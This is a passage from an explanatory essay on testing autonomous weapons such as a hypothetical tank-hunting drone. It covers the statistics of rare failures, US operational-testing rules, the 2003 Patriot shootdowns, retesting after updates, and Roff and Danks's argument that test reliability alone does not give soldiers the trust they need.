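Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain why extra simulation can't fix this. The gap between a simulated failure rate and a live one comes partly from chance, which shrinks as the two samples grow, and partly from the simulator's bias, which larger samples don't reduce. In their worked example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, or 3.4 per cent. An improved simulator then produces 1,415 near misses in 50,000 runs, or 2.83 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2.7 to 3.0 per cent. That interval applies only to the simulated car, and the real car's rate could easily be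 outside it.

In the example, the simulator is acceptable if its estimate is probably within two percentage points of the road estimate. That tolerance would be useless for a drone with a limit of 0.1 per cent. Checking the simulator closely enough at such low rates could take thousands of live flights, which the simulator was supposed to make unnecessary. The Department of Defense recommends analysing live and simulated data together, partly to find where the simulation departs from reality. This seems a safer use of the combined data than producing a single reassuring rate.

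### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers met these limits long before they had to test a drone's recogniser. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software whose failure could crash an aircraft. Software that just met a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions would run for an average of about ten billion hours before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would expect to wait 114 years to see a failure.

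The two NASA researchers also rejected the usual ways around this. Engineers can extrapolate from how quickly software improves as they fix it, but for six experimental programs, just finding the last fault that needed fixing would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million inputs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment with 27 versions of a program, shared failures were much more common than independence would predict. Three recognisers trained on similar photographs would presumably share mistakes too.

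Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a more modest requirement or give up on proving reliability by experiment. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise calls the levels that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest". This limit is less of a problem for the hunting drone than for an airliner, because one failure in 1,000 half-hour missions is one in 500 hours, which testers can check. Ashmore (2014), writing from Britain's defence research laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in all cases.

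*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND research organisation, applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to show that the cars did no worse on those.

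The 2020 paper by Zhao and colleagues was partly a reply. Its method needs only 69 million miles without a death if assessors are already 90 per cent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, but 476 million if they are 10 per cent confident. The paper also considers a car that has driven its 69 million miles in one city and then moves to another. The car needs about 19 million more miles there if assessors are 99 per cent sure that the second city is no more dangerous, and about 170 million more if they are 80 per cent sure. An army that moves a drone from a test range to a war should probably be less than 80 per cent sure that the new conditions are no more dangerous.

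The companies responded by putting cars into service gradually and counting miles and crashes as they went. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports about 220 million miles without a human driver up to March 2026, with 94 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo (2026) says its cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week, so they have probably passed RAND's 275 million. This is much better evidence than anyone had in 2016, though Quartz (2026) notes the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads.

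However, most of that evidence came from cars already in service, and RAND had asked what a company could show before release. An army can't easily collect evidence the same way. Peacetime flights don't include a real enemy, and if the army gathered the equivalent of Waymo's miles in a war, its weapons would cause unintended engagements while it was still measuring how often they happen.

### Which failure rate is acceptable

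An army can use statistics to work out how many test flights it needs to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, but not to decide whether that rate is low enough. US policy doesn't set an acceptable rate. At 1 in 1,000, an army would expect ten unintended engagements in 10,000 missions. Whether this is acceptable depends on who would be hurt, what the missions would achieve, and what the army would do without the drone.

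The last point needs a comparison. RAND could use national crash statistics, but weapons testers often have no good equivalent. The Department of Defense suggests judging autonomous systems against human performance standards, but acknowledges that relevant standards may not exist. Armies would need to know how often their own crews attack the wrong vehicle under the same jamming, in the same light and with the same civilian traffic. Measuring this also takes many trials. If crews make such a mistake in 2 per cent of missions and the drone does in 1 per cent, testers need about 2,300 missions by crews and another 2,300 by the drone to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

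A lower error rate per mission may not mean less harm. Suppose crews with guided missiles fly 1,000 missions and attack the wrong vehicle in 2 per cent of them, which makes 20 mistakes. If drones are cheap enough that the army launches 5,000, an error rate of 1 per cent makes 50 mistakes. The army might also destroy many more tanks or shorten the war.

A stricter limit on the failure rate also takes longer to test. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, testers need almost 30,000 flights without a failure, which would take about eight years at ten flights a day. During those years the army would keep using its existing weapons, which may be worse.

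## Field trials with troops and retesting after changes

The hunting drone's failure rate depends partly on the soldiers who use it. They draw the box, set the time limit and decide whether to launch, so a tired platoon may not match the rate that the company's engineers achieve. Operational testing therefore measures the drone and its users together. Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, contains the American procedures for operational testing of autonomous and AI-enabled systems.

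The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, showed the manual in force and unchanged in July 2026. The manual helps implement Directive 3000.09 and may need revision once the department updates that directive. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, as the drone's recogniser did. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until procedures for testing them mature. Lockheed Martin's dogfighting software used reinforcement learning, so it would fall outside the manual, but the department's general rules on operational testing would still apply.

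### What the programme plans and hands over

The office that manages the drone's development, usually called the programme, needs a test strategy for the drone's whole life. The strategy includes a data card, which records where the training photographs came from and how people labelled them, and a model card, which describes the recogniser's purpose, its performance in various conditions and its weaknesses. The strategy must also explain how testers will evaluate soldiers and drone as a team, how they will simulate rare or dangerous conditions, and which measurements they will repeat after fielding.

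The test organisations then write detailed plans for the trials. For the hunting drone, a plan would have to:

- identify conditions that might push the drone outside its expected limits, and decide which of them to test first;
- explain how the test data relate to the training data, and which data are real and which synthetic;
- state when, how and how often engineers train the recogniser, including during the trial;
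- relate any change in performance to earlier tests.

The manual does not set a number of flights or a pass mark. Programmes scale the testing to the risk, and testers define what would make it adequate. The manual suggests measuring how different the test pictures are from the training pictures, and how closely they match the place where the army will fight. If both sets of pictures came from the same summer farmland, but the army expected to fight in winter, the trial would do badly on both measures even if the drone scored well.

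Testers can't judge any of this without the company's data. The programme must give them the training data, the trained model and its technical specifications, and must secure the legal rights to use them. The manual also calls for testers to help shape the contract, so that they can access the company's computing environment and see its training settings in enough detail to check its performance claims. The company never receives the testers' independent dataset. If the contract leaves out the testers' access, the programme may have to buy it later, when the company has no competitor.

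### Who judges the results

Testers use the results to judge how well the drone performs its mission (effectiveness), how well troops can use and maintain it in the field (suitability), how well it survives attack (survivability) and whether its warhead destroys the target (lethality). A drone could be effective but unsuitable if its lens fogged every morning and only the manufacturer's technicians could clean it.

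An enemy can attack the recogniser as well as the airframe, so survivability tests must include data poisoning, evasion and "interrogation" (querying an AI system to learn about it). An enemy who recovered an unexploded drone might show its recogniser thousands of pictures and note which tanks it missed, and testers can run the same experiment first.

The company wants to sell the drone, and the programme wants to deliver it on time and within budget. Hawley (2017), a psychologist who worked with the Army's Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* that programme offices measure themselves mostly by schedule and funding, and rarely have the time or money to redesign a system and test it again. If the programme also judged the trial, it would have a reason to choose easy conditions and explain failures away. An operational test agency therefore plans the trial,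 reserves the independent data and evaluates the results. It may use the company's test results, but it decides how much weight to give them.

DOT&E oversees these agencies. Its authority comes from both statute and department policy. For weapons on its oversight list, any departure from the manual needs its approval. It also sets standards for the data that programmes collect after fielding. Weapons off the list get less outside scrutiny, although Directive 3000.09 requires operational testing for them too.

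DOT&E's independence is less useful to outsiders if they can't read its findings. The department cut the office back in 2025, and by August 2026 the office had removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Two senior Democrats on the congressional defence committees objected that openness about safety and effectiveness is among the office's most important functions.

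### Why the crew is part of the test

Suppose the army buys a version of the drone that sends pictures to an operator, who must approve each target. In the earlier example, the recogniser flagged 120 objects, of which 30 were not enemy vehicles. When operators study those 30 pictures at a desk, they reject 27, so the army expects three wrong attacks. In the field, with the word "tank" on the screen and eight seconds to answer, they might reject only nine and approve 21. Testing the recogniser and the operators separately would not reveal this difference.

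This habit of accepting a machine's advice too readily is called automation bias. It can get worse as machines improve. If the recogniser is wrong once in a thousand times, an operator may work for weeks without seeing a mistake and come to feel that careful checking is pointless. A one-day trial full of decoys keeps operators alert, so it can overstate how well they will do in service. Hawley quotes an American general who described the Patriot operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A more realistic trial would include long, dull shifts with an occasional error.

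Operators also need enough time to act. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) treats the delay between a failure and its correction as a key part of the risk, because the weapon can keep doing damage until someone stops it. Suppose a supervised drone takes eight seconds to dive. The operator needs three seconds to notice the dive, four to see that the target is a bus and two to send an abort command, and the radio takes another second. The command arrives two seconds too late, even though the operator did nothing wrong and every part worked. Testers can time each step, and engineers can then add an alarm or make the drone wait before it dives.

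Manual 5000.101 requires testers to assess whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm, how usable the controls are, and whether the instructions are good enough. One way to make the controls understandable, according to the Department of Defense, is to indicate clearly which actions the operator has to take and which the weapon will take by itself. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for developmental testing, wants tests of "calibrated trust" while engineers can still change the design cheaply. Calibrated trust means relying on a machine about as much as its performance deserves. (Roff and Danks argue that soldiers need a deeper kind of trust as well.)

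### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. Each battery's radar tracks aircraft and missiles, and its computer classifies them by programmed criteria. An operator must authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the battery fires unless someone stops it, which makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon in that mode.

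Early on 23 March 2003, Kuwait time, a battery destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, the computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just the threat from Iraq, and were so broad that a jet descending to land could meet them.

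Identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query, should have caught the mistake. The Tornado did not answer the encrypted query, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments may not have shown. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the airspace. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning only that the battery had no direct link to headquarters.

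The crew saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them, got no reply to their query, and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. According to a US Central Command report described by FlightGlobal, they were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks, and the battery had engaged a real Iraqi missile the day before. Scharre writes that the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a person approved the launch. The crew followed their rules of engagement. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had not focused on identifying false alarms. The inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed if the crew had waited. The junior defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame".

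Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before anything fired. The batteries could stay in automatic mode, which gave these combinations:

| Mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Cannot fire | Waits for an operator's approval |
| Automatic | Cannot fire | Fires unless someone stops it |

On 2 April, according to Hawley, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who was in charge at battalion level, ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them, but the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Hawley says the missile's seeker searched for the ballistic missile and found the jet instead. Scharre considers this possible but writes that Army investigators were still unsure.

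An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews in both accidents had done what they were trained to do. The Army's own investigation criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". Hawley's view is more useful to a tester, because a reprimand does little to stop the next director from making the same mistake, but an on-screen warning that "ready" will fire the missile might prevent it.

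### What realistic trials might have shown

Counting failures in trials would probably not have predicted either accident. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, according to Scharre, and Patriots shot down two of them, or about one in 20,500. Testers using the zero-failure formula would have needed about 61,000 sorties without a shootdown to show that the rate was lower than that, more than the coalition flew. Yet the Patriots had only 11 engagements in the war, so the two shootdowns made up about 18 percent of them.

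Testers would have had a better chance of finding problems if they had built a few trials around likely faults. They could have flown a jet towards a battery on a normal landing approach with its IFF switched off. They could have given a new crew missing codes, a relayed radio link and a crowded screen, and simulated the launch. After the Tornado was lost, a short exercise with a false missile track might have shown what "ready" meant in automatic mode.

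These trials are easy to design in hindsight, but testers before the war would have had many other combinations to try. Some of the problems were already known, however. Scharre quotes a Defense Science Board task force that found poor IFF performance in "many training exercises", and Hawley writes that earlier operational tests had produced some of the same kinds of incident. The Army didn't act on these findings, and more testing would have made little difference unless someone had used the results.

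Hawley partly blames timing, because most serious evaluation comes just before a programme is approved, when the design is nearly complete and changes are expensive. In later tests of Patriot upgrades, crews still had incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events didn't follow the script. This is a good reason to run trials in which the crew doesn't know what is coming.

Trials should also penalise hesitation. In *Trust in the Machine*, Montgomery (2019) imagines an American destroyer whose captain has set its defences to wait for permission to fire. When the alarm sounds, the crew have less than five seconds before missiles hit, and the ship is lost. The story is fiction, but a crew trained to doubt every warning could die in much the same way. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that defence against a mass missile attack needs a high level of automation.

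A fair trial would mix real attacks with false alarms in an unpredictable order and score the crew on both. For Patriot, testers could also have measured how long a crew could wait and still stop a real anti-radiation missile. If, for example, the crew could safely wait 40 seconds, and the computer usually stopped classifying a descending jet as a missile within 25, the crew could have learned to wait with little added risk.

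### Which changes call for new tests

The standby order changed what a routine command could do, even though Patriot's software stayed the same. Directive 3000.09 uses a weapon's operating states to track changes in its behaviour. An operating state is the weapon's status at a given moment, and a state transition matrix shows which states can lead to which others. The Patriot table above has four states, so there are 4 × 3 = 12 possible transitions between them.

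The hunting drone might have 12 states, such as cruising, searching, diving and aborting. Each could in principle lead to 11 others, which makes 12 × 11 = 132 transitions. Suppose engineers add a thirteenth state, in which the drone has found a tank near civilians and circles until the civilians leave. This adds 12 possible transitions into the new state and 12 out of it, for a total of 156. The design would forbid many of these, but testers have to check that the forbidden ones cannot happen. For example, the drone must not go from circling to diving after its time has run out.

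Adding states increases the number of longer sequences even faster. With 12 states there are 1,452 possible sequences of two transitions, and with 13 there are 1,872. Sequences matter if the drone's software carries information from one state to the next. After an aborted dive, for instance, it might resume searching with the old target still in memory.

After a software change, the Department of Defense requires tests that identify any new operating states and check that critical safety features have not degraded. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) can order extra tests of each new or revised state. A change to the state transition matrix, which describes how the weapon moves between states, may require another operational test of the whole weapon.

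This method suits hand-written logic better than machine learning. A drone with a retrained recogniser might attack different objects while every state and transition stays the same, so the matrix would not show the most important change.

The directive gives no worked examples, but its rules would probably apply to the hunting drone roughly as follows:

| Change | Tests needed | New senior review? |
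|---|---|---|
| Retrained recogniser, same targets | Recognition and safety tests, with some flights | Only if the algorithms differ substantially from those approved |
| New circling state | The state, its transitions and the crew's understanding of it; perhaps the whole drone | Only if the change is substantial |
| Supply lorries added as targets | Recognition tests with civilian lorries; trials with troops | Probably |
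| Adapted for use in snow | Winter flights | Probably, if the approval covered only summer |
| Enemy covers turrets with matting | Trials against matting | Unclear if the drone itself is unmodified |
| New launch procedure, same software | Trials with troops | Probably not |

The last two rows are the easiest to miss. The rule on repeat reviews refers to modified versions of an approved weapon, but an enemy can change its tactics, or a commander can change a procedure, without anyone modifying the weapon. In 2003, a new launch procedure contributed to a death within two weeks of its introduction. The directive requires monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use, which should cover both cases, but someone still has to decide whether a change is large enough to need a trial.

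### Monitoring after fielding

Manual 5000.101 requires programmes to set criteria for when a fielded system needs new tests. Testers must also help programmes detect data drift, which happens when the data a system receives in service begin to differ from the data used in training and testing. If 2 per cent of the objects in the drone's trials scored between 0.6 and 0.8, just below the threshold for an attack, and 9 per cent do in service, testers can see that something has changed without identifying the objects. The Department of Defense also wants testers to support automatic alerts and ways to disengage a system or return it to an earlier version.

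Data is much harder to collect for this drone than for driverless taxis, which usually come back with their recordings. A successful drone destroys itself and its recordings, and jamming may stop it from sending pictures first. Most of the data would come from missions with a working radio link, so the army would know least about the missions where failures are most likely. The army could send another aircraft to photograph what each drone hit, but this would be expensive and sometimes dangerous.

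Returning to an earlier version can also bring back old weaknesses. If engineers retrained the recogniser because the enemy had begun to use matting, the earlier version would still be vulnerable to it.

### Weekly updates and learning in use

The department wants software faster, and its guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect in September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). If the hunting drone received an update every week, testers flying ten missions a day would complete 70 before the next version arrived. Even 70 flights without a failure would show only that the failure rate was below about 4.2 per cent, which is about 40 times the limit of 1 in 1,000.

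Testers therefore have to rely partly on evidence from earlier versions and concentrate on what has changed. The manual calls for as much automated testing as possible and lists differential testing, which runs similar programs on the same inputs and treats disagreements as possible faults. If the old and new recognisers disagree about 400 pictures out of a million, people can examine all 400 within a day, and testers can recreate the most worrying cases in flight. But the comparison won't reveal mistakes that both versions make, and the stored pictures won't include camouflage that the enemy has only just invented.

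Weekly testing can also let a bad version through by luck. Suppose a version that isn't good enough has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the company submits such a version every week, and the results are independent, there is a 93 per cent chance that at least one passes within a year. Reusing the same hidden pictures also lets engineers gradually adjust the recogniser to suit them, just by seeing which versions pass. Under the manual, the independent dataset should grow over time, which would help if the new pictures arrived quickly enough.

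Retraining crews is harder than updating software. Operators learn where a particular version tends to go wrong. An update may correct those mistakes and introduce others, so their experience could mislead them. An army can test a recogniser on a million pictures overnight, but it can't put a platoon through a field trial every week. It might sensibly update the recogniser often but change the controls, operating states and procedures rarely, and run a new field trial whenever it changes them. Troops would still need some trials with new recognisers, to check that they had noticed the difference in how the recogniser behaves. Engineers could keep the limits on area and time in separate code that a recogniser update cannot alter.

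A weapon that keeps learning in use has no fixed version to test. If a hundred reusable drones each learned from their own flights, the army would soon have a hundred different recognisers, and a test of one would be weaker evidence about the others. The manual doesn't prohibit such learning. It requires testers to characterise unexpected behaviour as a system learns, but they can't do that in advance for data nobody has seen. The directive's rule on repeat reviews would also be hard to apply, because the algorithm might drift far from the approved version without any single update prompting officials to ask whether it had changed substantially.

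The army could avoid much of this by freezing the recogniser in the field, sending new pictures back to base, and retraining and testing it there before releasing an update. Until the update arrived, the drone could not adapt to new camouflage, and soldiers would have to use a version the enemy might already know how to fool.

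## Roff and Danks on why reliability is not enough for trust

Field trials can show how often the hunting drone and its crew make mistakes in conditions that testers chose, but in a war soldiers also have to decide whether to launch it in other conditions. In *Trust but Verify* (*Journal of Military Ethics*, 2018), political theorist Heather Roff and philosopher and psychologist David Danks argue that a good test record is not enough for that decision. They think soldiers need a deeper trust, which depends on understanding a weapon's "values, beliefs, and dispositions", and that armies currently give them no way to develop it.

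### Two kinds of trust

Roff and Danks, in *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, the slides for a talk on the same argument, distinguish thin trust from thick trust:

| | Thin trust | Thick trust |
|---|---|---|
| What the trusted thing or person must be | Predictable and reliable | Interpretable and sensible |
| What the soldier knows | What it will do | Why it will do it |
| Where the trust holds | Known contexts only | New contexts too |
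| What it suits | Equipment | Fellow soldiers |

A soldier needs only thin trust in a rifle. She knows that it fires when she pulls the trigger and that mud may jam it, and any further explanation of its behavior is mechanical.

Thick trust, by contrast, comes from knowing why someone acts, which lets others predict what that person will do in a new situation. Suppose a squad expects to find a house empty, and a family runs out of the door. The squad never rehearsed this, but its members expect the corporal at the front to hold fire because they know she doesn't want to kill civilians.

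### The argument step by step

Put together, the abstract and the slides give this argument:

1. Thin trust requires strong predictability. It suits equipment, but it holds only in known contexts.
2. Battles change quickly, and training can't cover every situation, so soldiers need thick trust in one another.
3. A truly autonomous weapon can behave in new ways in familiar contexts and can adapt to unfamiliar ones. Soldiers therefore can't predict it well enough for thin trust.
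4. Soldiers are also unlikely to know why the weapon acts, which they would need for thick trust. Human ideas of reasons, beliefs and desires may not even apply to it, particularly if it learns.
5. Current acquisition, training and deployment prevent soldiers from gaining that knowledge.
6. So soldiers have no route at present to the trust that appropriate, ethical use of these weapons requires.

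Roff and Danks call it paradoxical that making a weapon more autonomous can reduce trust in it. An army gives a weapon more autonomy to help it cope with the unexpected, but the same flexibility makes its behaviour harder to foresee. Roff and Danks limit this claim to near-future weapons.

In the Increment interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks ties predictability to what the person giving the order intended. He imagines someone ordering a robot to clear a room of hostile forces without knowing how it will move through the room or whom it will treat as hostile. Not knowing its path may be harmless, but not knowing whom it will shoot is a good reason not to send it. A weapon could take a surprising route on every mission and still be predictable enough, as long as it attacked only what its commander intended. The third step is therefore strongest for weapons whose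 choice of target, and not just their route, varies with the situation.

### Which weapons the argument covers

The slides are about machines that select and engage targets without human intervention, recognise and respond to shifts in context, and make plans that go beyond an immediate goal. Directive 3000.09 counts a weapon as autonomous even if it has only the first of these abilities.

The hunting drone selects its own targets, but it doesn't plan, and if refugees fill the road it carries on as before. It is autonomous under the directive but too simple for the argument as stated. The argument would fit a more capable successor, whose commander might order it to stop an armoured column from reaching a bridge before dawn and leave the method to its software. It could search for the tanks at once, wait beside a ford, or follow a fuel lorry that might lead it to the column. A soldier near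 the ford would have trouble guessing which of these it would do.

The slides also distinguish planning from learning. The successor could run fixed software and still surprise people with its plans. Freezing the software between updates makes a weapon easier to test, but it doesn't answer the argument.

Part of the argument applies to the simpler drone too. Soldiers who have seen its results over summer farmland know what it does there, but they can't tell what it will do in snow if they don't know whether its recogniser responds to the shape of a turret or to the mud on it.

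### How current practice prevents thick trust

With ordinary equipment, a company designs the product, an acquisition office buys it, testers check it, and soldiers receive it with a manual and a short course. That is enough for a rifle, because a manual can list what a rifle does. The company's engineers know most about why the successor drone selects one plan over another, but they don't deploy with the platoon. The soldiers may have trained with one another for a year and with the drone for only a week.

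War on the Rocks (2025) also argues that if operators defined trustworthiness, armies would measure it by whether troops adopted a system, and would spend more on interfaces, repeated live field tests and performance in degraded conditions. It calls this version of trust the hardest to achieve, but only because of how the United States now buys weapons.

Roff and Danks claim in their 2018 abstract that current processes "preclude" deeper trust. That may now be too strong for the United States. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, set up by the Department of Defense in 2023. But calibrated trust depends on a machine's performance, so it is closer to accurate thin trust than to thick trust.

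### What they say about testing and simulated combat

Although the article has "verify" in its title, neither its abstract nor the slides mention test and evaluation or simulated combat. Both discuss acquisition, which normally includes testing, so their criticism may also apply to how armies test. The slides suggest that soldiers and weapons train together in boot camp or on low-stakes missions, but they don't propose using simulators or having testers measure trust.

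*What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, a training card for British defence project teams, connects the argument to testing more directly. It credits the 2018 article with three proposals: better training, transparent design and ongoing evaluation. It then matches these to requirements in JSP 936, the British policy on dependable AI. The slides have no item on ongoing evaluation, so it is safer to credit that proposal to the card and to British policy. The card also omits the slides' most distinctive idea, a specialist handler, and describes adaptive weapons as ones that learn, whereas the slides include weapons that only plan.

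Roff discussed testing separately in a 2024 interview with the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York. She counts testing, verification and validation before a war among the conditions for meaningful human control of weapons. She was the primary author of the Department of Defense's AI ethics principles, and says that their supporting document spends a lot of time on testing for this reason. But she says the military lacks modern test ranges, time on them, and people with the skills to test autonomous systems. Requirements are another problem, because a range of acceptable behaviour is much harder to specify than a radio frequency.

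Danks told Increment that developers need to work out how to tell users where a system will work and where it probably won't. Tests can supply much of that information, so the argument doesn't make them pointless. They give soldiers good reason for thin trust and show where that reason no longer applies.

### Handlers, joint training and a different development process

Roff and Danks offer three remedies and suggest that armies may need all of them. One is a specialist handler, like the handler of a military dog, who would get to know the successor drone. The rest of the platoon could trust the drone because they trusted the handler. The comparison shows that something like thick trust doesn't require the trusted party to have a human mind. A dog can't explain its behavior, but a handler who has worked with it for a year can often tell whether it has smelled explosives or a rabbit. Baker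 (2021), in *The Robot Dogs of War*, also recommends comparing autonomous weapons to military dogs, and to mercenaries, rather than to the robots of science fiction.

A drone would be harder to get to know than a dog. People can see a dog's fear or excitement, but a recogniser may make mistakes in a pattern that nobody would guess. A software update could also change the drone overnight and make much of the handler's experience out of date. If the drone explodes on its target, the handler has no chance to know it individually, although that matters less if every drone carries the same software.

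Armies would also have to find the handlers. In the Carnegie Council interview, Roff asked how the military could put people skilled at repairing robots in every squad when it can't find enough of them for its test organisations. She pointed out that repairing a robot is an entirely different skill from being a Navy SEAL. She was talking about maintainers, but a handler would need much of the same knowledge.

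The whole unit could also train with the weapon, at boot camp or on missions where a mistake would do little harm. The successor drone might fly without a warhead for some months and only report what it would have attacked. Soldiers would see it succeed and fail, and might begin to notice what leads it to select a target.

However, this may only give them more thin trust. Soldiers can't rehearse every situation with one another either, but they can fill the gaps with what they know about people in general. They have no such knowledge about the drone. The experience is also weak statistical evidence. If a platoon flew 40 missions without a wrong attack, it could be 95 per cent confident only that the rate of wrong attacks on such missions was below about 7.2 per cent.

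Joint training would be more useful if it also tested how well the soldiers understood the drone. Trainers could describe situations that the soldiers had never seen the drone face, ask what it would do, and then run those situations in a simulator. Suppose soldiers who had trained with the drone predicted its action in 34 of 40 new situations, while soldiers who had only read its test results managed 22. That would be evidence that the training had taught them something about why the drone acts as it does. If both groups managed 22, the soldiers who had trained with the drone might wrongly feel that they knew it.

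Simulators could provide more of the training. Government Executive's *Soldiers Don't Trust Robot Battle Buddies. Can Virtual Training Fix That?* describes a proposal by Daniel Yurkovich, a Marine Corps major, to give each marine a robot with a removable AI unit. The unit would start with roughly what a marine learns at infantry school. The marine would connect it to a game console, train it in a virtual environment, and put it back in the robot for live exercises or operations. People who shape a machine's behaviour and see the effects may understand it better than people who receive it ready-made, but Yurkovich's experiment was inconclusive. The scheme would also leave every marine with a slightly different robot, so testers would have to check each one or stop marines from changing anything that affected the use of force.

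The remaining remedy is a new development and acquisition process, so that everyone understands the weapon and its uses. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, give the example of a soldier driving in a partly unmanned convoy, who needs to know what the system will do if it meets an obstacle. Engineers could let the driver ask "what if" questions and get answers in plain language, but they need to include this feature in the original requirements. Testers could then check whether the answers were true.

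Some evidence suggests that explanations help. Konaev and colleagues describe experiments with a simulated robotic mule that accompanied a squad. People understood it best when it displayed its intent, its logic and the possible outcome. Information about its uncertainty didn't increase their trust further. But the explanations covered simple decisions, such as returning to base in a way that saved time. Explaining why a recogniser mistook a bus for a troop carrier is much harder. Konaev and colleagues also wrote in 2021 that AI methods with built-in explanations had generally been less accurate. A false explanation could be worse than none, because if the screen showed "turret and tracks" when the recogniser had responded to mud, soldiers would trust it for the wrong reason.

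The development process seems the most important of the three remedies, because if the engineers can't find the reasons for a weapon's behaviour, a handler can't learn them and a platoon can't pick them up in training.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some people object that soldiers can rely on machines but not trust them, because trust between people involves good will and the possibility of betrayal. A drone that hits the wrong vehicle has failed, but it has not betrayed the squad the way a comrade who runs away has.

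Roff now holds something close to this view. In a 2024 Carnegie Council interview, she says she cannot stand the word "trust" for machines, because "They are not individuals. There is not a relationship." She prefers "justified confidence", meaning a conclusion from test results that a system will behave in a certain way under certain conditions, with a confidence interval for its failure rate. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 claim that soldiers need interpersonal trust in a weapon. It is more consistent with her 2019 Carnegie Council interview, in which she wanted researchers to stop asking whether AI will ever be a moral agent and to work on making its behaviour morally acceptable.

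The objection weakens the case for the word "interpersonal" more than it weakens the argument. Thick trust assures soldiers of one another's good will, but it also lets them predict what a comrade will do in a new situation. A drone has no good will, but soldiers still need to predict what it will do. Justified confidence isn't enough for that, because it covers only the conditions in which the weapon was tested. The argument also works without the word "trust". Success in known conditions doesn't justify relying on the weapon in new ones unless the soldiers, or someone they can ask, understand what drives its behaviour.

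*Trust in AI*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, takes a middle position, arguing that people can trust an AI system by having certain expectations of its behaviour, without attributing intentions or morals to it. But it says reliability and interpretability don't guarantee trust, and that armies also need to change their command structures, culture and leadership. Spayne's *What Does Trust Mean in the Context of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems?* (2023) lists trustworthiness, control and reliance separately. This is useful because a soldier under orders may have to rely on a drone that she can't control and doesn't consider trustworthy.

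### Keeping the weapon within known limits

An army could avoid much of the problem by using a weapon only where it knows how the weapon behaves. In the 2024 Carnegie Council interview, Roff describes a weapon almost exactly like the hunting drone. It attacks only tanks, or only certain radar signals, within a geographic box. People choose the set of possible targets but don't know which one it will attack.

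Such limits can lower the drone's worst-case failure rate. Suppose it fails in 0.1 per cent of missions in tested conditions, but one mission in 20 involves untested conditions, where its failure rate is unknown. The overall rate could be anywhere from about 0.1 per cent, if the drone never fails in untested conditions, to about 5.1 per cent, if it always does. If tighter limits reduced the share of missions in untested conditions to one in 200, the overall rate would be at most about 0.6 per cent.

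McFarland, in *Reconciling Trust and Control*, observes that people who talk of trusting an AI system accept some uncertainty about what it might do, while lawyers usually ask whether people can reliably guide it. Limits on use strengthen control, so soldiers need less trust. Danks also favours a form of control. He told Increment that a person should consider the weapon and its context and make a "go/no-go decision" before the mission starts. It may be impossible to recall the weapon later, and an enemy would try very hard to use any off button.

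But limits on use protect people only if someone notices when the weapon has gone beyond them. Danks says that engineers are very good at building systems that are reliable in particular contexts, but not necessarily at building ones that recognise a change of context. The commander may not notice either, if jamming has cut the radio link. Tight limits would also remove most of the reason to build the successor drone, because confining it to known targets, places and tactics would make it much like the hunting drone. So the objection works for simple autonomous weapons, but it doesn't refute Roff and Danks's conclusion about more flexible ones.

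### People are unpredictable too

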